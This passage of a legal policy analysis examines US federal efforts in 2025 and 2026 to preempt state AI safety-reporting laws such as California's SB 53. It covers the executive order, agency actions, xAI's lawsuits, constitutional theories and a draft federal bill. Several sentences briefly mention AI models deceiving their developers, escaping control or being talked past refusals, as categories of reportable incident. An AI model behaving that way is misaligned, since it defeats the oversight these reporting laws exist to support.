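Supporters had a precedent for a ban without a replacement in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states from taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that advocates of preemption often cite the act, but notes that it covered one well-defined activity and had an expiration date. The act is a better precedent for limiting charges on AI than for ending safety reports, because it deprived states of revenue but not of information about dangerous failures.

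## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, about a week after Republicans in Congress dropped preemption from the defense bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He instructed the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use their existing powers against state AI laws. He signed the order about three weeks before SB 53 was due to take effect.

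Trump argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups, that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's own borders. His example of forced bias was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". The first two complaints fit frontier reporting laws poorly, because start-ups mostly fall below the $500 million revenue threshold and a report to Cal OES doesn't change what a model tells its users. The complaint about borders fits best. For example, Illinois's duty to report incidents, enacted seven months later, is not expressly limited to models used in Illinois.

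### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

The Supremacy Clause doesn't mention executive orders, which are instructions from the President to the agencies he supervises. Such an order can displace a state law only if the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power, and no statute gives him a general power over state AI laws. The December 2025 order did not itself "preempt, repeal, or invalidate" any of them (Mondaq, *March 2026*, 2026). States can keep enforcing their laws until a court blocks a specific one (Farmer, *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, 2026). When California's SB 53 took effect in January, it therefore imposed the same obligations on developers as it would have without the order.

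Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, made this argument within days, writing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argued that agencies lack this authority too, because the Constitution places all lawmaking power in Congress, and Congress has tried and failed to preempt state AI laws.

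The administration's answer is that it is enforcing existing federal law. Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and he told agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". He did not claim that the order itself voided any state law. Until that standard exists, the administration's position is that some state laws already violate the Constitution or conflict with federal statutes and regulations, and that the Justice Department can ask a court to confirm it.

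EPIC is right about the order, but its claim that the White House cannot preempt through "administrative actions" is too broad if it covers every kind of agency action. Federal regulations can displace state law when Congress has given the agency authority to issue them, as one did in *Geier*. The legal effect of each part of the order therefore depends on what Congress has already authorized the relevant agency to do.

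### The Task Force and the list of "onerous" laws

Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. Inconsistency with the President's policy determines which laws the Task Force challenges, but the Task Force needs a separate legal ground to have a court strike one down. The order suggests that state laws may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or be otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. In April, the Task Force joined its first case, a suit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

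The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws and laws that the Task Force should challenge. Trump did not define "onerous", but he required the department to flag, at a minimum, laws that make models alter their "truthful outputs" and laws that may force AI companies to "disclose or report information" in ways that breach the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

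Of the order's provisions, the disclosure language is aimed most directly at duties like those in SB 53. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and a company can argue that a mandatory report is compelled speech. But Trump only told the department to look for reporting laws that may be unconstitutional, and its opinion would bind no court. The argument is probably stronger against SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework than against a confidential incident report to Cal OES, which resembles the accident reports that companies in other industries file with regulators. The department could also have listed SB 53 simply because it found the law onerous, without any constitutional theory.

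A place on the list would have put a state at risk of a federal lawsuit and the loss of federal money, without changing developers' obligations to the state. Mondaq thought in March that the list might include SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, while the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) presumed that it would include Colorado's AI Act.

The department missed the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the evaluation was still unpublished, and Jung found the same on June 22. There is no sign that the department has released it since, so the federal government appears never to have formally classed SB 53 as onerous.

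A White House official told Axios in April to expect more progress in the coming weeks and months, and the Commerce Department did not comment. Axios attributed the delays to the difficulty of quickly writing novel policies that would survive in court. The delay may also have helped the administration, because a state can't easily challenge a list that doesn't exist, but its legislators still have to consider that a new law might end up on it.

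But the missing list also delayed other parts of the order. The department couldn't deny broadband money to states with listed laws until it had listed some, and the FCC's deadline would start only when the list was published. The Task Force didn't need the list to sue, and it sued without waiting for it.

### Broadband money

Alongside the list, the Commerce Department was supposed to issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds in BEAD, the broadband program to which Senator Cruz had tied the 2025 moratorium. These funds are for purposes other than building networks. Mondaq put them at about $21 billion, or $420 million per state if split equally. The threat Cruz's committee had described was about $10 million per state, also assuming an equal split.

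The administration's legal footing is weaker than Cruz's would have been. Cruz was asking Congress to attach a condition to money that Congress had provided, while Trump told an agency to attach a similar condition without a new statute. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) quotes Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, who said that Congress established the program and that the government "is limited in the way that it can unilaterally change the conditions". Trump's order allows for this limit, since the notice was to exclude states only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A court might decide that the law allows no exclusion. Jung found in June that the notice, like the list, had not appeared.

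Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who gets the money. Each agency was to determine whether it could require states receiving these grants not to enact AI laws that conflict with the order, and require states that already had such laws to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while receiving the grant.

If California accepted a three-year research grant on those terms and the agreement covered SB 53, reporting to Cal OES would in practice become voluntary, as it would under the House moratorium. But the agreement would last three years instead of the moratorium's ten, and California could refuse the grant.

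### The reporting standard the FCC might consider

Only the order's FCC provision could have led directly to a requirement that AI developers give information to a federal body. Within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list, the FCC's chairman was to open a proceeding on whether to create a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The order does not specify who would have to report under that standard, whether they would report to the FCC or the public, or whether the standard would cover safety incidents, unreleased models, or something more modest, such as consumer labels. The FCC could also hold the proceeding and adopt no standard. If the Commerce Department had published on time, the proceeding would have had to start by June 9, 2026. Because Commerce didn't, the FCC has no deadline, and it doesn't appear to have opened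 the proceeding.

If the FCC had gone ahead, the effect on the states would have depended on how demanding its standard was. California could have accepted a strict standard in place of its own incident reports, under the clause in SB 53 that lets Cal OES designate equivalent federal rules. A standard limited to consumer labels might not have conflicted with SB 53. The worst outcome for visibility would have been a deliberately light reporting standard, with the FCC arguing that heavier state duties were an obstacle to it. Cal OES might then have lost its reports while the FCC received very little.

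A federal standard would also have raised the First Amendment problem that Trump told the Commerce Department to look for in state laws. The First Amendment restrains federal agencies as much as states, so if requiring a developer to describe its safety incidents to California is compelled speech, requiring it to describe them to the FCC is too. The argument that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce wouldn't apply to a federal standard, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate that commerce.

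The FCC's authority is doubtful as well. Congress created the agency to regulate communications by wire and radio, and it would have to show that training an AI model falls within that role or that some other statute covers it. Venzke questioned whether the FCC or the FTC could regulate AI or preempt the states. In December 2025, EPIC and two other groups filed comments in an FCC proceeding about barriers to building wired networks, opposing what EPIC describes as an attempt by the FCC to preempt state AI policy.

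### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The FTC is the only agency given a task by the order that is known to have put a preemption theory in writing. Trump asked it for a statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices, in Section 5 of the FTC Act, preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The FTC missed the March 11 deadline too, and its spokesman told Axios in April that the statement would come out "very soon". On July 1 the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a proposed version by July 31.

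As DiResta summarizes the proposal in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, people reasonably expect AI systems to aim for accuracy because companies market them as tools built to give the best answer they can. Under this theory, a company that secretly steers its system toward another objective deceives its customers, and a state that requires the steering by law is demanding what federal law prohibits. The FTC (2026) concluded that federal law implicitly overrides such a state law wherever the two conflict. It gave Colorado's AI Act as an example, saying that the act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives.

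The theory's weak point is that the FTC objects to *undisclosed* objectives. A company could apparently follow a state law and tell its customers that it was doing so, which would satisfy both governments and make the conflict that the theory needs much harder to find. The FTC could fall back on the looser argument that the state law is an obstacle to federal purposes, but Congress wrote Section 5 as a general rule against unfair and deceptive practices, and it is difficult to infer from that a purpose of keeping states out of AI.

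EPIC argued that complying with a state consumer protection law isn't deceptive, and that a company that ignored such a law would be more likely to violate Section 5. It also worried that the threat of a federal case would discourage companies from obeying valid state laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the FTC that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. EFF (2026) added that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also warned of "jawboning", where officials pressure companies to change what they publish without taking formal legal action.

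On November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast still described the FTC's statement as proposed. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC interprets its own statute, and judges could find that interpretation persuasive or reject it.

The proposal has little bearing on frontier reporting, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not dictate what a model answers. A company's own safety framework might commit it to blocking requests for help with a cyberattack, but the proposal allows that. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no issues for the FTC, though a company that overstated how rarely its system makes mistakes could still be acting deceptively.

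That last point is close to SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, and the FTC has continued to pursue companies over allegedly deceptive claims about what their AI products can do. It has also withdrawn from cases that might burden AI companies more broadly. DiResta's key example is its decision to set aside an order against the company Rytr. A federal ban on deception could therefore apply to a developer that lied about its safety record, but it would not make the developer produce a record.

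### The framework for Congress

Trump also asked two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or states' own purchase and use of AI. Other topics could be added to these exceptions, but the order did not list safety reporting by frontier developers.

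These exceptions limit only what the advisers can recommend to Congress. The order sets no similar limits on the Task Force or the Commerce Department, so as written it lets the Justice Department sue over a state child safety law, even though the White House has promised not to ask Congress to override such laws.

The White House released the framework on March 20, 2026. Axios described it as a four-page list of priorities rather than a concrete plan. In it, the White House asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The phrase "undue burdens" leaves unclear whether state reporting requirements would be preempted. OpenAI could argue that sending New York a report within 72 hours is an undue burden, and New York could answer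 that a company with a legal department can easily write a one-page report.

The call for legislation is the part of the order most likely to displace a reporting law, because Congress has the power to do so and the agencies don't. By June, Jung thought the administration had moved its effort to legislation, "where it should be". The bills that followed differ on how much state law to override, and after the November elections Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

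### Utah's HB 286

The White House helped stop one state from receiving frontier incident reports, without using any legal power. HB 286, Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act, broadly resembled SB 53. It used the same computing threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Unlike SB 53, it included a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.

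Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, sponsored the bill. A House committee approved it without dissent in January. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and viewed it as "unfixable". Roll Call, which obtained a copy of the one-page memo, reported that it offered no legal justification. The bill then died in the Senate.

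The office gave no constitutional or statutory reason because it didn't need one. Utah had no law to defend, and no court had to find a conflict with federal law. The memo's effect is hard to judge because state bills often fail for ordinary reasons. EPIC estimates that more than 80 percent of the AI bills introduced have not become law. Broadband Breakfast's judgment that the White House "helped stop" the bill seems about right.

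The memo also shows that the order's exception for child safety protected little. HB 286 was partly a child safety bill, and the White House opposed all of it. If the White House had objected only to the frontier provisions, it could have asked Utah to pass the child protection plan alone.

Fiefia had objected to the executive order when Trump signed it. He supported a national framework but wanted it to come through Congress, and until then, he said, "states should be allowed to protect their people." In June he joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing a House draft bill's three-year freeze on state AI laws. That month he also unseated a state senator in a Republican primary, with 69.5 percent of the vote. His public disagreement with the White House over AI does not seem to have hurt him much, at least in that district.

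Roll Call expected the threat of lawsuits and lost funding to influence lawmakers aligned with the administration more than others. The frontier laws are consistent with that. Hochul, a Democrat, signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to.

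Utah's reports would have partly duplicated California's, but they would have gone to a state with different politics and an office devoted to AI. A Republican legislature that had seen incident reports might have given Congress useful evidence when it came to write a national rule. Informal pressure is also harder to contest than preemption. California can ask a judge whether a federal statute displaces SB 53, but Fiefia had no comparable way to contest the White House's position on HB 286.

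## Lawsuits against state AI disclosure laws

Companies that object to a state law can ask a federal court to block it without waiting for Congress. A company sues the official who enforces the law, usually the attorney general, and argues that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. If the company shows that it will probably win and would be harmed in the meantime, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while the case continues.

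An injunction normally protects only the parties that asked for it, a limit the Supreme Court enforced in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). If OpenAI won one against SB 53, Cal OES would lose its right to OpenAI's incident reports, but Anthropic would still have to file. Anthropic could then sue on the same grounds. A ruling from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, would bind the judge in Anthropic's case. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, where judges could disagree.

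As of the end of November 2026, nobody appears to have sued over California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. In July, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* listed all three among the laws that a broad ruling in another case could endanger, and mentioned no suit against any of them. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, and OpenAI supports all three. xAI brought both of the lawsuits filed so far, which concern two other AI laws.

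### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers post it on their own websites and send nothing to a state agency.

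xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI claimed that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) identifies these as claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

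Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data law on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue before California had tried to penalize it, because the state had not ruled out doing so, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A frontier developer could probably use the same reasoning to challenge SB 53 without breaking it first. Bernal found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract. He also doubted that the training data law was vague, since it lists what a summary must contain and xAI had used the word "dataset" easily throughout its complaint.

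On xAI's First Amendment claim, Bernal reasoned that the summaries help people choose between AI products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his example of a customer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence what its models say, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. California won at this stage, but Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced evidence.

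In its appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) described the judges as skeptical of xAI and said they cited recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure. The court had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). AB 2013 remains in force, and Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are complying with it.

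### The Justice Department in Colorado

xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026 to block its AI Act, which President Trump had criticized in his December order. Two weeks later the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force intervened on xAI's side. Jung writes that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, that the court blocked it fully three days later, and that this was the Task Force's first win.

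The challengers got the Act replaced before any court had ruled on their suits, according to Broadband Breakfast. A judge can suspend a law with the state's consent without deciding whether it is constitutional, which would reconcile that report with the account of a suspension. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices, on May 14, five weeks after xAI sued. Polis had supported the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, so the suit may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

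A state attorney general can therefore suspend a law by declining to defend it. Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, seems unlikely to do that with SB 53, though a successor might. The Justice Department could also sue California, but Jung expects it to have a harder time without a private plaintiff. A free speech claim would be especially difficult, since the right not to speak belongs to the developer.

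### Compelled speech

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome of a compelled-speech claim often depends on which of three tests a judge applies:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when the government dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
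- The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising. It allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

Judges used to apply the *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures by businesses. Their choice of test became less predictable after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion was a controversial subject. Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny for AB 2013. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want the most lenient test.

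The Ninth Circuit has since struck down or upheld disclosure laws largely according to whether they ask for facts or opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024) quotes the court's objection that companies would have to describe their practices "in language prescribed by the State." Platforms still had to publish their existing terms of service. The court didn't rule on that requirement because X had dropped its challenge to it on appeal, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024).

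Oregon won *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a case over a law that makes drug companies report price information to the state. The Ninth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Koh, classed those reports as commercial speech because they contain economic facts about particular products on the market. California, New York and Illinois had all filed in the case.

The ruling most useful for predicting whether SB 53 would survive in court came on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It found that requiring them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violates the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California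 Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk-report requirement failed because it calls for predictions about uncertain events and judgments about strategy on a politically contested subject.

#### The case against SB 53

A developer could argue that its safety framework is a risk report of the kind the court rejected in *Sanchez*. California requires the framework to cover ten topics, including when a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how the company would respond. Explaining either means predicting events that have never happened. People disagree about how likely AI catastrophes are, and a developer that considers the danger exaggerated would still have to discuss it publicly on the state's terms. In the climate case, the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes such mandates, argued that "the state as ventriloquist is no better than the state as censor," according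 to Legal Newsline's *California's 'ventriloquist' act has business world on its knee*.

The challenger would also argue that a framework on a website isn't commercial speech, because it offers nothing for sale. The Chamber of Commerce made this argument about climate reports, warning that states could otherwise require companies to disclose anything an audience might want to know, even executives' political affiliations. The challenger would add that California could get the information by less intrusive means, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure, which the court preferred in *Sanchez*. Several large developers published safety frameworks before SB 53.

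#### The states' defense

California could answer that SB 53 requires each company to disclose its own policy, not the state's opinion. The law sets no minimum standard, so a developer can write that it considers catastrophe unlikely and explain why. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, and a safety framework is arguably a similar policy. A framework also describes the company's own product, whereas climate risk reports covered legislation, litigation and harm to reputation, most of which lies outside a company's control.

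The state could add that businesses choose AI suppliers partly on safety, so a safety framework informs their purchases. California made a similar argument for its climate reports, according to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026), saying that investors use the information to price risk and that voluntary reports are selective. That argument failed, but it may be stronger for AI, because the customer is buying the product that the report describes. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass casualties is about as compelling an interest as a state can claim.

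California's argument is weakest on alternatives to the required disclosures. The framework's ten topics go well beyond what a customer needs, and sending it to Cal OES instead of publishing it might meet some safety goals. Under the reasoning in *Sanchez*, the framework and the published risk assessments look vulnerable, but the differences from that case are large enough that California could win. The basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and intended uses, resemble the AB 2013 summaries and are much less vulnerable to challenge.

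*Sanchez* may change on further appeal. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the panel split 2 to 1, with Judge Mark Bennett arguing that even a company's own emissions data are not commercial speech merely because investors find them useful. If that view prevailed, California would also find it harder to defend requiring companies to disclose basic facts.

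### Publishing compared with reporting in confidence

A confidential report to Cal OES seems easier to defend because the company doesn't have to say anything to its customers, but confidentiality alone won't defeat a speech claim. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped California from requiring charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors, although the state had promised to keep the names private. The Ninth Circuit relied on that decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), when it blocked a requirement that online businesses prepare confidential assessments of whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

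Confidential reports also fit poorly into the commercial speech cases, because states usually defend disclosure requirements as helping buyers or investors, who don't see confidential reports. California could instead compare SB 53's reports to those that regulated industries routinely file. According to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025), the trial judge in the climate case rejected a similar comparison with securities filings because the climate laws applied to companies generally. The comparison is stronger for SB 53, which covers a single industry, although Cal OES has few of a normal regulator's powers.

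The best defense of SB 53's incident reports is that they are mostly factual. Only the explanation of why an event qualifies calls for judgment, and that judgment is about something that has already happened inside the company. If a judge applied strict scrutiny anyway, California could argue that keeping the reports private was the narrower option. It would help if Cal OES could show that it uses the reports, because the Supreme Court noted in the charity case that California had hardly used the donor lists in its investigations.

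The confidential summaries about internal use are more open to legal challenge because they contain predictions about catastrophic risk. However, SB 53 asks a company to summarize assessments it has carried out and doesn't tell it what to conclude. In *NetChoice*, the court objected mainly to making businesses judge whether speech is harmful, and suggested that requiring them to report other kinds of risk to the government might be acceptable. Whether an unreleased model could escape its developer's control is an engineering question rather than a judgment about speech.

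SB 53's publication duties are therefore the most likely to be struck down. If courts struck down only those duties, Cal OES would still receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, employees would keep their protections, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would remain. In New York, the Department of Financial Services would still receive incident reports, summaries and ownership filings, and could still require more by rule. Illinois could still require annual audits and see at least the redacted results.

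If a court struck down the duty to publish frameworks, federal officials would lose more than California officials, because they can read a published framework but have no right to the confidential reports. The same is true of officials in the 47 states without a frontier law. The Midas Project couldn't have compared OpenAI's conduct with the company's framework in February if the framework hadn't been published. California would lose access too, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to send the framework to Cal OES, but the Attorney General could still subpoena it if the duty to write and follow one survived.

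That last condition is uncertain. SB 53 has a clause preserving the rest of the law if part of it is struck down, but a judge would have to separate the duty to write and follow a framework from the duty to publish it. California's emissions law has a similar clause, but the Ninth Circuit sent the question of which parts could survive back to the trial judge. Legislators could avoid the problem by also requiring developers to file their frameworks confidentially with Cal OES.

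### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Supreme Court has long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has not legislated. A law that favors local companies over outsiders usually fails. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats both alike fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona lost in *Pike* because its order would have forced a cantaloupe grower that already packed its fruit in California to build a packing plant in Arizona.

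A challenger to SB 53 would argue that a developer writes one framework for the whole country, so the ten topics California requires become a national standard that nobody outside California voted for. The law might also require a company to tell Cal OES about an incident in Texas involving a model that no Californian had used. If all fifty states did the same, the company would have to report to fifty offices during an emergency.

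*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) gives states a strong defense. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small enclosures, and almost all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes what businesses do elsewhere. If California can require Iowa farmers to rebuild their barns before selling pork there, it can probably require an AI developer to file a short report. The three states also define a critical safety incident the same way, which keeps the combined burden low.

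The trial court dismissed the same kind of claim early in the climate case. Mondaq reports that the court dismissed the claim against the law on risk reports because the businesses had not stated a valid one, and they declined to try again. It dismissed the claim against the emissions law only for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the merits.

A Commerce Clause claim is more plausible against a single application of SB 53 than against the whole law, for example if California required a report on an incident at a company with no real connection to the state. New York's law is safer because it covers only models with a link to the state. Illinois's law is probably the most exposed of the three because it sets no such limit on incident reports. Unlike a speech claim, a successful commerce claim would threaten confidential reports as much as published ones.

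### Conflict with federal policy when there is no federal statute

Challengers could also argue that SB 53 conflicts with the President's policy of light regulation, even though Congress has never enacted that policy. They have one helpful precedent, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California disclosure law. The law required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, so that Holocaust survivors could claim on them. The President had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France that relied on a voluntary process instead. The Court held, 5 to 4, that California's mandatory disclosure interfered with his foreign policy.

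The administration could compare *Garamendi* to its June 2026 order, in which it chose voluntary testing of AI models over mandatory rules. But *Garamendi* rested on formal agreements with foreign governments about a diplomatic dispute. SB 53 regulates safety at companies that mostly operate in California, which is a more traditional subject for a state. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a presidential memorandum could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even to carry out an international court's judgment, and described the cases on executive agreements as narrow.

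For domestic policy, the states' best precedent is *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). After Congress let federal oil price controls expire, oil companies argued that it had left in place a federal free-market policy that barred Puerto Rico from regulating gasoline. The Supreme Court refused to find preemption without a federal statute or constitutional provision to support it. The situation with AI is similar because the federal survey of developers ended in 2025 and no statute forbids a replacement.

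Because SB 53 offers to accept an adequate federal reporting rule, it is also hard to describe the law as defying federal policy. This is currently the weakest of the three theories against SB 53. An agreement with a foreign government on how developers should report AI incidents could strengthen the theory, and the President might be able to make one without a vote in Congress.

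## The federal bills that would replace state reporting

In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws but offered no federal rule in their place. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an exchange in which states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models and developers would report safety incidents to the Commerce Department. In July the two introduced a bill with stronger federal reporting duties and narrower but permanent limits on state law. In November Trahan, who wants to loosen those limits, began rewriting the bill on terms that Obernolte has not accepted.

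### The Great American AI Act draft

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page discussion draft that four other House members, two from each party, also backed. Legislators publish discussion drafts to collect comments before they introduce a bill. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that she joined him because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

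The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, which now tests models by agreement with their developers. The draft defines these incidents as unauthorized access to a model's weights, failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, and loss of control. Developers would have to report them even if nobody was hurt, whereas no state law requires reporting a theft of weights that hurt nobody.

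The second kind of event is so broad that, read literally, it could cover every time a user persuades a model to answer a question it should have refused, and CAISI might receive thousands of trivial reports. The draft also leaves out California's category for models that deceive their developers. It exempts companies with $50 million or less in revenue in the preceding year, while California, New York and Illinois require incident reports from frontier developers of any size.

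Developers would have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, as in California, and the report would contain little more than the date and the reasons the incident qualifies. They would have to report an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The 15-day rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so the draft, like California's law, leaves unclear whether a company that has reported to law enforcement must also file the ordinary report. If it doesn't have to, CAISI might never receive a report on the most dangerous incidents.

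The draft is weakest on internal use. CAISI would have to open a confidential channel through which large developers could report catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. But the reporting section does not require companies to use it, and the draft sets no schedule. The Commerce Department might have made reporting mandatory by regulation. Without such a rule, developers would have stopped sending summaries to three states without having to send them to anyone else.

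In other respects the draft would have spread information more widely. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports sent to CAISI, including attorneys general in the 47 states without a frontier law. Cal OES and New York's DIGIT could not, so they would depend on their attorneys general to pass reports on. Every six months, large developers would also have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, and the draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI to run the system.

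A developer that broke the reporting rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a violation would count separately. A report filed 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The US Attorney General or a state attorney general who had opted in could sue, but a federal suit would stop a state from suing over the same violations. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks these penalties may be lighter than the states' in some cases, because New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations and do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

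One confidentiality clause could have undermined enforcement. When a company provides information to CAISI under CAISI's general duties, the clause bars every level of government from using it to regulate the activity it describes. Those duties include reviewing audits, so an audited company could have argued that nobody may act on the results, even though another clause directs CAISI to refer problems to the Attorney General. Companies submit incident reports under a different section, so the bar probably doesn't cover them.

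In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model for three years. The definition of development that Bullock quotes covers what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft preserves generally applicable laws and rules on activities after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. Trahan's office said the clause would also displace AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

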